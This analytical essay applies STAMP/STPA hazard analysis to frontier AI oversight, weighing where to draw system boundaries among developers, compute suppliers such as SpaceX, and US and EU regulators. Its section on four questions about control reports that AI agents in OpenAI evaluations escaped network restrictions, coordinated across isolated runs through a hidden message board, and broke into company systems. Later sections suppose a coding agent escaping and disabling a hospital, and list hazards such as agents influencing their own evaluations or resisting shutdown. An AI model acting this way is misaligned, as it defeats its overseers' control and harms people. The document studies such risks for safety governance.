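# Choosing system boundaries when modeling frontier AI oversight as a control structure

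## What a control structure is and who takes part in frontier AI oversight

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The companies that train these models, the governments that regulate those companies, and various firms in between all help keep the models from doing serious harm. Safety engineers describe such arrangements with a control structure, a hierarchy of controllers (people, organisations or programs) that act on what is below them and receive information back. An oversight model is an analyst's diagram and description of the control structure for frontier AI. The AI model is the trained system that these parties oversee.

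Before drawing the oversight model, the analyst has to decide whom to include. Everyone else becomes part of the environment, which also includes outside conditions such as electricity prices.

A deal from 2026 shows how hard that decision can be. In May, SpaceX leased its Colossus 1 data centre, which holds roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips, to Anthropic. The two are rivals, because SpaceX had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, the developer of the AI model Grok. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, reported Musk's announcement on X that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" (computing capacity) if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The press release did not mention this right, and Roytburg found it unclear whether the contract does. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk himself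 would decide what counts as harm, and saw a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

The terms in the two companies' securities filings look more ordinary. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared them and found that either party may cancel on 90 days' notice. Under the October version, neither can give notice until an initial period ends, in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other.

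SpaceX could be modeled as part of the safety system around Claude, Anthropic's AI model, or as one of the outside conditions that Anthropic has to plan for. Musk's statement suggests that SpaceX holds something like an emergency brake, while the filings suggest that it is a landlord that may one day leave for commercial reasons, a risk Anthropic should treat much like that of a power cut. Choosing between these readings requires a more exact definition of control.

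### The control loop

The simplest example is a thermostat, which Leveson and Thomas (2018) use in their handbook for practitioners. The thermostat is the controller, and its goal is to keep the air in a room, the controlled process, within a range of temperatures. A sensor supplies feedback by measuring the current temperature. The thermostat uses that feedback to update its process model, which represents how warm the air is, how warm it should be, and perhaps how fast its temperature changes. If the model indicates that the room is too cold, the thermostat takes a control action by turning on the heating. As the air warms, new sensor readings update the process model, and the thermostat turns the heating off when the air reaches the right temperature.

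According to Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the controller of any process needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. SpaceX has a way to act on Claude if Musk's reclaim right exists. It is much less clear whether SpaceX can observe what Claude does, since the filed terms that Cape Fear Advisors compared concern money, capacity and notice.

Many accidents start in the process model. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. Sensors on the landing legs were meant to signal the landing, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these false signals but did not account for them in the software's requirements, so the software registered a landing and cut the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up.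 No part had broken, and the controller acted correctly given its process model, which wrongly showed that the craft had landed.

Leveson's theory of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), generalises from cases like this one. Under STAMP, accidents come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour, and a broken part is only one way control can become inadequate. There are four kinds of unsafe control action. A controller can give a command that creates danger, omit a command that safety requires, give the right command too early or too late, or stop too soon or carry on too long. Accidents can also happen when the controller does everything right but the process does not respond.

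STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method that Leveson built on this theory for finding such problems before an accident. It has four steps:

1. The analyst states which losses to prevent, what the system is and where its boundary runs, and which states of the system are hazards.
2. The analyst draws the control structure.
3. The analyst goes through the control actions and works out how each could become unsafe.
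4. The analyst looks for reasons why that might happen, such as late feedback or a faulty process model.

The results of STPA become safety requirements. The method comes from fields like aerospace, and its use on frontier AI is recent. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, explored whether developers should adopt it. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, then applied it and two related methods to a hypothetical but typical developer whose staff use AI agents to write code.

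### From one loop to a hierarchy

Real systems contain many control loops arranged in levels. Leveson and Thomas draw a simple version of commercial aviation with four levels, where height on the diagram represents authority. Air traffic control sends instructions to the flight crew, the crew gives commands to the aircraft's automation, and the automation operates the aircraft's physical systems. Feedback travels back up. The crew and the automation are therefore each a controller of the level below and a controlled process for the level above.

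Leveson extends the hierarchy much further up. In her general scheme for a regulated industry, legislatures pass laws; agencies turn the laws into regulations and certification; company managers turn those into policies, budgets and procedures; and the people and machines at the bottom run the physical process. Audits, incident reports and risk assessments go back up. Each level needs a different kind of process model. The manager of an oil refinery has to know how well the staff maintain the safety equipment. The oil company's chief executive knows far less about any one refinery but needs a view of all of them.

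Engineers use "control" broadly. Leveson counts insurance, courts, workplace culture and self-interest as controls, and she denies that safety always requires government regulation, as long as someone suitable carries each responsibility. An arrow on the diagram also doesn't imply obedience. Leveson and Thomas explain that an arrow from air traffic control to the crew shows that a channel for instructions exists. Pilots may still mishear or ignore the instructions, and the purpose of the analysis is to find out what happens if they do.

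Delay also matters. Leveson points out that safety standards can take years to write, which may leave them behind the technology they govern. The usual remedy is to give responsibility to lower levels, where information arrives sooner. In frontier AI, the lower level is often the developer, the same party the standards are supposed to constrain.

### Losses, hazards and the environment

A loss, for Leveson and Thomas, is the loss of anything that stakeholders value and are not willing to give up: lives, property, clean water, secret information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside turn out as badly as they can. The environment consists of the things outside the system whose behaviour can affect it. Leveson puts the relation in one line:

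Hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ loss

Leveson's example is a chemical plant, where the loss to prevent is death or injury among the people who live around it. That loss requires toxic chemicals to escape, wind to carry them towards homes, and people to be in those homes. The plant's engineers can keep the chemicals in, but they can't control the wind and usually have no say over the homes. Homes tend to get closer over the years, because people want to live near their work or because land beside a smelly plant is cheap. Leveson advises including the conditions over which a system's designers have some control, so she draws the boundary around the plant and treats the wind and homes as part of the environment. She defines the hazard as an uncontrolled release of chemicals.

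If the wind happens to blow a release out to sea, nobody is hurt, but the hazard has still occurred. Engineers call such an event an incident, and they have as much reason to prevent the next release as if people had died.

The analyst could instead draw the boundary around the whole district, including the local government. Officials can zone land, plan evacuations and arrange medical care, so the presence of homes within reach of a release becomes a state that someone has a duty to prevent, rather than a fact about the surroundings. The wider boundary adds both hazards and ways to deal with them. The wind stays outside the system in either case. Even with the narrow boundary, Leveson makes the plant's designers responsible for giving the authorities outside it the information they need for emergency planning.

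A hazard must also be a state that the system should never be in. In aviation, two aircraft flying closer together than the minimum separation is a hazard. An aircraft being in flight is not, even though it could crash, because an aviation system has to fly aircraft. By the same reasoning, "a developer has a very capable AI model" is a poor hazard, since developers build such models on purpose. Carlucci and colleagues offer a better one, in which safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the AI model in use. A developer can work to prevent that mismatch at all times.

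### The parties to frontier AI

The supply chain of an AI model starts with chips. Companies such as Nvidia design them, and foundries, most importantly TSMC in Taiwan, manufacture them. Cloud providers put the chips into data centres and rent out the capacity. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic runs its models on hardware owned by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and that it has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases.

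Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use this capacity to train AI models and run them for customers. Many of the customers are deployers, businesses that build an AI model into their own products or daily work. Deployers have a lot of influence over developers. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprises that pay by use, according to Kahn, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Fine-tuners train a finished AI model further on their own data, which can change its behaviour. Some do this through a developer's service, while others download the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and work on their own machines.

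Users give the AI model its tasks, for good or bad ends. Regulators and legislatures set rules, so far mostly for developers. Carlucci and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that assess catastrophic risk. A European code of practice also obliges frontier developers to evaluate and reduce systemic risks. The last participant is the public, which includes people who have never used an AI model but may still be harmed by one.

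This order follows the flow of goods and services. Copying it straight into a control structure would be a mistake, because vertical order there means authority. A cloud provider comes before the developer in the supply chain, but it belongs above the developer in the hierarchy only if it can constrain what the developer does. Companies also fill several roles at once. Google designs chips, rents out data centres and develops AI models, and it also rents computing power from others. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reported that SpaceX now makes more than half its money from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google. A box in an oversight model therefore stands for a role, and one firm may need three boxes.

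### Why the boundary comes first

In STPA, the analyst sets the system boundary in the first step, before drawing any controllers, because Leveson defines hazards as states of the system. An actor outside the system cannot be part of a hazard. Like the wind at the chemical plant, it can only affect whether a hazard leads to a loss.

If the boundary encloses only Anthropic, the chips it rents from SpaceX are part of the environment. The analyst can list a hazard like "monitoring of an AI model stops when computing capacity falls" and have Anthropic prepare for SpaceX withdrawing the chips. But the analyst can't list "the owner of the chips goes on supplying an AI model after learning that it does harm", because the owner is outside the system. If the boundary also encloses SpaceX, the analyst can list that hazard and ask who at SpaceX would decide to cut off the supply, on what information,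 and how fast, since ninety days would be slow in an emergency.

The rest of the analysis depends on the list of hazards. Leveson and Thomas have the analyst trace every unsafe control action to a hazard and every hazard to a loss, so an analyst who misses a hazard is likely to miss the safety requirements that would have come from it. They allow hazards to be added later, but that helps only if somebody notices the gap, and an actor missing from the diagram is easy to overlook.

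Responsibility also depends on the boundary. Leveson argues that once it is set, designers can be responsible only for the factors they can control, including requirements passed down by the designers of a larger system. Two analysts who draw the boundary differently may therefore disagree about who should have prevented a harm even if they agree on all the facts. Carlucci and colleagues describe drawing boundaries as interpretation, and think different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly arrive at different control structures and hazards. In their view, this is normal for qualitative safety methods, which are meant to leave such judgements open to audit. But an auditor can check a boundary only if the analyst has recorded it and explained the reasons for it.

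## STAMP's rule for drawing the boundary, and oversight that nobody designed

Under STAMP's controllability rule, the system boundary encloses the accident-related conditions that the system's designer has some control over. Leveson regards a system as an abstraction, so whoever defines it may draw its boundary anywhere. Since no boundary is correct in itself, she looks for the most useful one. She recommends this one because safety engineers expect designers to eliminate or control hazards, and designers can only do that with things they can change.

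The designer of an air traffic control system, for example, can influence how far apart aircraft fly but may have no say over visibility or pilots' alertness, which also help determine whether two aircraft that come too close collide. That is why the hazard in aviation is a loss of separation rather than the collision itself.

Leveson and Thomas repeat the rule in their handbook, but their wording leaves its limit vague. They put inside the boundary the parts over which designers have "some control", and say that losses may involve parts of the environment over which the designer has "only partial control or no control at all". "Some control" and "partial control" can easily mean the same thing, so the same part could fall on either side of the boundary. This hardly matters for a chemical plant, where only the nearby homes are a doubtful case, but in frontier AI most of the actors are doubtful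 cases.

### Systems inside larger systems

Every system is part of a larger one, and Leveson points out that the larger system has control over larger hazards. She gives the example of an automatic door, which is dangerous anywhere if it closes on someone. In a building, the door must also open on request in case of fire. On a train, a door that always opens on request could drop a passenger onto the track, so it must stay shut while the train moves but still let people out in an emergency between stations. An engineer who studied only the door would consider people getting caught in it but miss the hazards created by a fire or a moving train.

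Carlucci and colleagues used this nesting in their analysis of a frontier developer. They drew the boundary at the edge of the developer's organisation and treated society as a stakeholder one level up, affected by what the developer puts out. The same event can be a different loss at each level. If someone steals an AI model, the developer loses intellectual property, while society may face the uncontrolled spread of a dangerous technology. Carlucci and colleagues stayed at the developer's level because they thought mixing the two would make the analysis too diffuse to produce actionable requirements.

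Nesting also explains why Leveson can limit designers' responsibility to what they control. Someone else, often at a higher level, should be responsible for the rest. Several parties can also have duties towards the same hazard. For example, the designers of a chemical plant create its safety features, and a government agency approves the design and inspects the result.

Leveson adds that analysts should study the larger sociotechnical system, meaning the people and organisations as well as the technology, partly because this can reveal cheaper ways to control hazards. For example, engineers may be able to control a hazard in a spacecraft launch through the spacecraft's design, the launch site, the launch procedures or the launch control system. If they look only at the spacecraft, they may sacrifice more of its performance than necessary when a cheap change to the procedures would have been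 enough.

Given these points, the controllability rule does not justify narrow work. But they depend on the assumption that somebody designs the system at each level and passes requirements down.

### Frontier AI has no overall designer

Nobody holds that position at the top of frontier AI. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) describes a chain that runs from the AI model to computing power, applications and deployment, crosses national borders, and has no single centre of control. Different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. Companies build models and decide what to do with them. Independent evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything, and governments can regulate only within their borders. In September 2026, the leaders of the largest frontier developers said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast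 and that none of them could slow down alone.

This makes the controllability rule hard to apply as written, because it refers to "the system designer", and neither way of reading that term helps anyone decide what to do. If frontier AI has no designer, nothing is under the designer's control and the boundary encloses nothing. An analyst could instead count everyone who shapes frontier AI as a designer, but then almost everything is under somebody's control, and the boundary encloses the whole industry, every government and much of the public.

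The way out is to ask whose decisions the oversight model is supposed to guide. That party is the model owner, which might be a legislature, a regulator or a developer. "Controllable" then means controllable by the model owner, either directly or through others whom it can oblige to act. Four possible owners show how much the answer varies:

- The US Congress can pass laws that bind developers operating in the United States, and it can create regulators and fund them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three bills now before it. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous AI models. The strongest of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow officials to limit how fast capabilities grow. None of the bills is law yet.
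- The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, enforces laws but cannot pass them alone. Writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, set out the powers it gained on 2 August 2026 under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It can demand documents, evaluate AI models, order corrections and impose fines, including on foreign companies that supply the European market. The fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A Commission spokesman said in September that it can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reported.
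- A small state outside the EU can also legislate, but a developer may prefer to leave a small market rather than change its product. The state has more leverage as a customer. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that governments ask suppliers who can stop a system and who checks that decision, and buy nothing from those who do not answer. The state can also prepare its own hospitals, banks and networks.
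- A developer decides what it trains, how its staff use the result, when to release it and on what terms. It cannot slow its rivals down, and it cannot call back the weights of an AI model after others have downloaded them.

Whether a company falls inside the boundary therefore depends on who owns the oversight model. OpenAI belongs inside a model owned by Congress or the Commission. For the small state, OpenAI is mostly part of the environment, except for whatever it agrees to in a government contract. For Anthropic, OpenAI is a competitor and also part of the environment, because Anthropic can only react to its pace. All these boundaries follow the controllability rule correctly, but readers can't check them unless the analyst names the model's owner.

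### Four questions about control

Naming the owner settles whose control counts, but it leaves open how much control is enough. Leveson's conditions for controlling a process (a goal, a way to act, a way to observe and a model of the process) are a good start. She also discusses delay. Commands take time to have an effect, processes take time to respond, and sensors may report only at intervals, and each of these lags limits how quickly a controller can correct a disturbance. For an actor in frontier AI, her conditions and the problem of delay lead to four questions:

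1. Can the model owner bind the actor, whether by law, by contract or in some other way? Without this, the actor will pursue its own goals, which may or may not include safety.
2. Can the actor change what an AI model does, or who is able to use it?
3. Does the actor get feedback that is good enough to keep its process model accurate?
4. Can the actor act before the harm is done?

Rosenbacke and colleagues set a similar standard. For them, control means that identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it and intervene in time to change the outcome. Someone with full legal authority who hears about a problem too late has no control in this sense.

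They also describe an incident that makes a good test. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose the model owner is the EU's legislature, and it wants to know how well a repeat could be controlled by OpenAI and the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models.

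The EU can bind OpenAI because the company supplies the European market. OpenAI can also act on its agents more directly than anyone else, though in the summer its actions did not always last. Its staff rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting. Feedback was the weakest point. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. OpenAI's process model stayed wrong despite these signals, much as with the Mars Polar Lander. The delay of about two months also means OpenAI fails the question about time.

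The AI Office exists under EU law, so the legislature can bind it. Its power to act is strong in the European market but weaker elsewhere, since withdrawing an AI model from sale in Europe would not by itself end a test inside a Californian laboratory. Its feedback was poor in July. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Feedback has since improved. The Commission has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and on 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is doubtful that the office could act in time, since its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers were about to begin, according to Stan (2026),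 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

Neither actor gets a clear yes to all four questions, so an analyst who insisted on four would leave both out and have almost nothing to draw. It makes more sense to put an actor inside the boundary if the owner can bind it, and in the environment otherwise. The analyst can then use the questions about action, feedback and time to find out what is wrong with the control an inside actor has. Each weak answer is a finding the owner can act on. Here, EU lawmakers could set shorter deadlines for reporting incidents or pay for more evaluators.

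### Several controllers with nobody above them

Political scientists call an arrangement like this polycentric governance. Several partly independent centres carry out oversight, and no single authority stands over them all. The idea goes back to a 1961 article by Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren on how American metropolitan areas, with their many overlapping local governments, organise public services. Elinor Ostrom developed it further and in 2010 applied it to global environmental problems. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026), a paper on AI agents that govern groups, describes the centres as fairly autonomous bodies that compete for the people they serve and may cooperate where both sides gain. Ostrom offered this as an alternative to choosing between a centralised state and a free market. *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities* (2026) contrasts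 polycentric governance, where jurisdictions often overlap, with monocentric governance, where governments are the only relevant actors and each has its own separate territory.

Rosenbacke and colleagues see frontier AI in these terms. Developers, governments, investors and the companies that deploy AI each have a means of control the others lack, and each can use it without waiting for the rest. They do not think adding a supervisor on top would complete the structure, because each supervisor would need another to oversee it.

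*From Firms to Computation* (2025) gives two arguments for having many centres: several jurisdictions trying different rules will find out sooner what works locally, and scattered veto points make it harder for any one interest to capture the whole. Both claims are plausible, but the paper presents them as part of an agenda for experiments and leaves the development of measures for comparing sites to future work.

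Safety engineers have studied the drawbacks more closely. Leveson, following the psychologist Jacques Leplat, warns that accidents are most likely where two controllers act on the same process or on processes that share a border. She cites a steel industry study in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where activities overlapped, although such areas accounted for only a small part of all activity. Her cases show several ways shared control can fail.

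Controllers can give conflicting orders. In 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. The onboard collision avoidance system and the air traffic controller gave the pilots opposing advice. One crew followed the system, the other followed the controller, and the aircraft collided. They would have missed each other if both crews had followed the same source.

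Shared control can also leave a gap. In 1994, American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. An officer on a surveillance aircraft thought she was responsible for tracking aircraft only south of the 36th parallel. The controller responsible for the area north of that line thought the officer was tracking aircraft there too, and acted on that belief.

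Finally, each controller may rely on the other to do something that neither does. At an iron and steel plant, a broken signal between two departments stayed broken because each was waiting for the other to repair it. Similarly, before the loss of a Milstar military satellite, nobody had tested the flight software with the data loaded for the launch, because every group involved in testing assumed another group had done so.

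These cases are limited evidence against polycentric oversight because accident reports record when two controllers failed together but rarely when one caught the other's mistake. The steel study compares incidents with the amount of activity, but areas where departments work side by side may be more dangerous for other reasons. Analysts can still use the cases to decide where to look for problems.

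A single frontier AI model could soon face four overlapping sets of checkers. The Commission can evaluate AI models itself. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and the SAFE AI Act would add government evaluators. None of the three bills in Congress would override stronger state laws. If one checker approves a release and another forbids it, the developer can usually be safe by obeying the stricter one. Mutual reliance is the greater danger. A Brussels office with 36 evaluators might rely on American tests for a risk that the Americans believed it was covering.

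Organisations normally solve such problems through a common superior. Leveson cites the researcher Faverge's suggestion that two groups coordinate less well the more management levels separate them from their common manager. She proposes that someone responsible for the larger system could set a rule for which source pilots must follow when they get conflicting advice in the cockpit. Washington and Brussels have no common superior, so they would have to agree on such rules themselves. An oversight model that includes both should therefore show the channel between them, or show that there isn't one.

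### The circularity objection

The controllability rule can seem circular. An analyst draws the boundary around what the owner can control, looks for hazards inside it, and recommends better control of things that were already under control. Actors the owner cannot control never enter the diagram, so the analyst never recommends bringing them under control, even though they may need it most. For example, the rule excludes a developer that no safety-minded government can reach, although being out of reach makes that developer more dangerous.

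The boundary also depends on current law. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, the government would gain control over AI models that companies use internally, and the boundary of a regulator's oversight model would have to move. Existing law would therefore set the boundary of an analysis meant to help decide which laws to pass.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe a systems safety approach in which analysts include as much of a system's development, operation and management as they need to trace its paths to the losses they have defined. This avoids the problem, because an uncontrolled developer would be inside the boundary as soon as it lay on such a path. But it is hard to know where to stop, because the paths to a catastrophe involving AI run through a great many people, most of whom no model owner can instruct. Tracing the paths is a good way to find out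 who matters, but the owner still has to work out which of those people it can give a duty to.

Leveson answers this objection in her treatment of social systems. She accepts that such a system may have evolved without anyone designing it, but argues that any effort to improve it is a redesign, which engineers can approach like any other. Her main example is drug safety in the United States, where companies, doctors and regulators each pursue their own aims and the combined result is not necessarily good for the public. Her analysis begins with the hazards: the public may be exposed to an unsafe drug, people may take drugs unsafely, or patients may fail to get a treatment they need. From these she derives requirements, such as long-term studies after a drug's approval and an independent board to review new evidence of risk. Analysts can then compare the existing structure with these requirements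 and redesign it accordingly.

Working in that order avoids the circularity, because the requirements come from the hazards rather than from anyone's current powers. If no controller can meet a requirement, the analyst has found a gap in the structure.

How much this helps depends on the model owner. It helps Congress a great deal, because Congress can create powers that it does not yet have. Its "some control" should therefore include whatever it could achieve by passing a law, so a developer that no current law binds can still go inside the boundary. The Commission has less freedom, because it has to work with the AI Act as it stands and can only propose changes to lawmakers.

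Leveson's reply is weakest where no owner has such power. In her drug example, Congress oversees the regulator, and the regulator decides what companies may sell in the country. No legislature has comparable authority over frontier AI worldwide. A small state can derive excellent requirements for OpenAI but be unable to impose them. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a contract binds only those who sign it, and that a developer facing a costly stop could move the work to a jurisdiction beyond the contract's reach. When weights are public, there is no company in which to place a supervisor. In these cases nobody can carry out the redesign, so the dangerous actor stays in the environment.

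The analysis still has to account for actors placed in the environment. Because STPA assumes the worst about conditions outside the system, the analyst has to expect uncontrolled actors to behave as badly as they can. The small state would assume that someone releases a dangerous AI model and would ask what its hospitals and networks need to cope. This leads to preparation rather than prevention, which is a real loss but accurately reflects what the state can do.

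When the system's owner can change the law, the boundary should have a date. Hashim and colleagues point out that under the SAFE AI Act the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt AI models almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. If the bill passed tomorrow, an analyst working for Congress could count on the emergency orders at once. The delayed measures would belong in a second version of the diagram, valid 18 months later, and the first version would have to show how the country manages without them until then.

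## Drawing the boundary around the developer alone

One of the simplest boundaries encloses only a single AI company. When that company owns the oversight model, this boundary follows from the controllability rule, because a developer can give orders to its own staff but not to a regulator or a rival. Carlucci and colleagues modeled this version in June 2026. They had no internal company data, so they built a generic developer from public documents: the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, companies' risk reports, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. They do not claim that any real developer works exactly like it. The controlled process is internal deployment, a developer's use of AI models inside its own organisation, which can begin well before a public release.

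### Control actions without a named owner

For the governance part of their work, Carlucci and colleagues used STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a method related to STPA for systems that the analyst knows only from a description. The analyst takes a document that sets out how people intend to run the system and checks who acts in each control loop, what they act on, and how they learn the result. Developers do not publish such a document, so the researchers compiled one from their sources. Where they found nothing about who governs a safeguard, they recorded a gap instead of guessing.

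This gave them a control structure with 21 rows, one for each control relationship, and 15 controllers. Five of the controllers are AI systems, such as an automated code reviewer. Four are pieces of infrastructure, and six are human roles, from the staff who review code to an executive in charge of safety. Carlucci and colleagues raised about 50 points about the structure's completeness and consistency. The public record was fairly full on technical safeguards but much thinner on who sets the policies behind them. Four control actions had no named executor:

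- maintaining the policy on which sensitive internal resources an AI model may use, including as its access grows;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and producing the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of an AI model when confidence in it drops;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, which SB 53 requires within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

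Someone may be responsible for a job even if no public document names them, as Carlucci and colleagues accept. A developer could find out by checking its own records, but a regulator with only the published frameworks could not. This is a problem for the duties that SB 53 imposes.

They also found that the executive in charge of safety may approve temporary internal use of an AI model before a full audit, but they found nobody with matching authority to narrow deployment. Their table does let the same executive restrict the scope of deployment when deciding how far to scale up. The missing authority is the power to pull back an AI model that is already in use, which matters most in an emergency. The table also lists no feedback channel for either of the executive's decisions, so it is unclear what information would lead the executive to change them.

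These results are the best argument for the narrow boundary. Each gap becomes a requirement that one organisation can meet, such as naming the person who can order a pause and specifying what that person must know. An analyst who modelled the whole of society might find that nobody can stop a dangerous AI model, but would have no obvious person to report this to.

### Harm to the public as a company liability

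Carlucci and colleagues also applied STPA to a simpler structure, in which a safety and security team, a software engineer and an AI coding agent act on the company's code. They identified eight hazards, including an agent having more permissions than its task requires, an agent acting faster than the people overseeing it can notice and intervene, an AI system influencing the criteria used to evaluate it, and technical dependencies preventing a safe shutdown. A developer can look for and prevent all of these.

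Drawing the boundary around the developer alone narrows the set of losses. Carlucci and colleagues counted only losses that developers and company executives would find unacceptable. They identified six: loss of intellectual property, of integrity in ethical standards or safety policies, of reputation, of revenue or shareholder value, of legal standing, and of human control over the company's infrastructure or code. The analysis can include harm to anyone else only as one of these losses.

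| Harm outside the company | Where it can appear among the six losses |
|---|---|
| People die or suffer injuries | Reputation, legal standing |
| Customers lose money or private data | Revenue, reputation, legal standing |
| A dangerous AI model spreads after a theft | Intellectual property |
| Authorities learn of an incident too late to protect people | Legal standing |

This translation changes what counts as success. Suppose a coding agent escapes its restrictions and disables a hospital's computers, and patients die. The developer's loss of control over its infrastructure is on the list, but it loses reputation, revenue and legal standing only if somebody traces the attack back to it. A company can sometimes protect its reputation by concealing an accident, without reducing the number of deaths. Including the loss of ethical integrity on the list gives some protection against this,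 but only as much as the company's own standards require.

The list of losses also affects priorities because, as Leveson and Thomas point out, analysts can rank STPA results by the losses they trace back to. If the list includes only company losses, executives deciding whether to pause a profitable AI model would weigh revenue the company is sure to lose against possible damage to its reputation, without giving separate weight to the patients.

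The safety requirements show the same gap. Carlucci and colleagues derived 24 constraints, three for each hazard, to prevent it, detect and correct it, and recover after a loss. The recovery measures include halting the AI system, auditing what it did and repairing the damage, but none of the 24 constraints explicitly requires the company to warn anyone outside. Leveson's chemical plant example also has a narrow boundary, but she gave the plant's designers that duty.

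### Does a narrow boundary require narrow losses?

Carlucci and colleagues feared that including harm to society would make the analysis too diffuse to act on. That is a good reason to keep the system small, but it does not justify counting only the company's losses. The boundary limits which hazards the analysis covers, but losses can occur outside it, as deaths in the homes near the chemical plant in Leveson's example do. Leveson and Thomas allow the analysis to include any loss that any stakeholder finds unacceptable.

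An earlier AI paper that shares an author, Sean Fillingham, includes a loss of this kind. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. The model covers the agency's monitoring system and the people who run it. The hazard is an unidentified bombing threat, and the loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area. The crowd is outside the boundary, and the analysis remains small and specific.

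Carlucci and colleagues could have added a seventh loss, death or injury outside the company, and traced their existing hazards to it. This would have taken little extra work, because an agent that acts faster than its overseers can intervene is the same hazard whether it harms the developer or a hospital.

Their concern is stronger for the largest harms they mention, such as humanity losing control over critical infrastructure or the planet. Those harms depend on many organisations, and one company's controls could not prevent every path to them. A developer can still list such a loss without modeling every path, since a hazard only has to lead to the loss under worst-case conditions. Carlucci and colleagues' definition of loss of control already refers to preventing "serious organisational or societal harms" in time. They admit that the company's perspective appears to understate the stakes,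 and they state the exclusion openly, as Leveson and Thomas advise.

### Causes that lie above the boundary

Some causes of a company's hazards also lie outside the company, a problem that a longer list of losses would not solve. The main analysis by Barrett and colleagues is a clear example because its scope is even narrower than a single company. It covers human controllers overseeing a process that contains an AI system, and only during operation. It leaves out the managers and regulators above those controllers, interactions with other systems, and people who deliberately subvert controls.

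Although the boundary leaves regulators out, they reappear in the paper's table of ways to lose control, where the first cause is that safety constraints from regulators are inadequate or missing. The paper explains that AI may develop faster than the rules, that governments and companies may disagree about acceptable risk, and that politicians may relax safeguards after a lucky period without accidents. The table also lists the characteristic of AI behind each cause. For this one it gives "AI development outpaces regulation", which describes legislatures at least as much as it describes AI. Including a legislature as a controller would have made it possible to ask which of its actions came too late and what feedback it lacked. Without one, slow lawmaking becomes a fixed condition that the people overseeing the AI system have to accept.

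Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) followed the same pattern earlier in *From Silos to Systems*, which adapted STPA into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They tried it on a system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin controller, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. In each case they drew three boundaries, around stages of development and use where the people involved said they had meaningful control. They considered a broader range of losses than Carlucci and colleagues later did, including the death of a baby, loss of patients' privacy and loss of artists' creativity.

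Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that those boundaries did not explicitly focus on governance, but governance still affected what happened inside them. In the storyboard case, an analyst responsible for ethical and safety questions might not have time to review a dataset before the product launch. Fixing that means asking who sets the launch date and who can postpone it. In the sepsis case, doctors control the warning system if they are free to ignore it, but a rule requiring them to use it could reverse the direction of control, so that the system constrains their decisions. A modeler who leaves out whoever makes that rule can record the reversal but cannot recommend a different rule.

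A developer-only model can also cover less than the whole developer if it leaves out management. In the STPA diagram by Carlucci and colleagues, the highest controller is the safety and security team. Executives count as stakeholders, so the analysis protects their interests, but it doesn't examine their decisions as control actions. In one of its loss scenarios, a controller knows the safe action but would suffer organisational or personal consequences for taking it. Executives usually determine those consequences through budgets, targets and promotions, so they belong in the diagram even when the boundary is drawn around the company alone.

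### The case for including regulators

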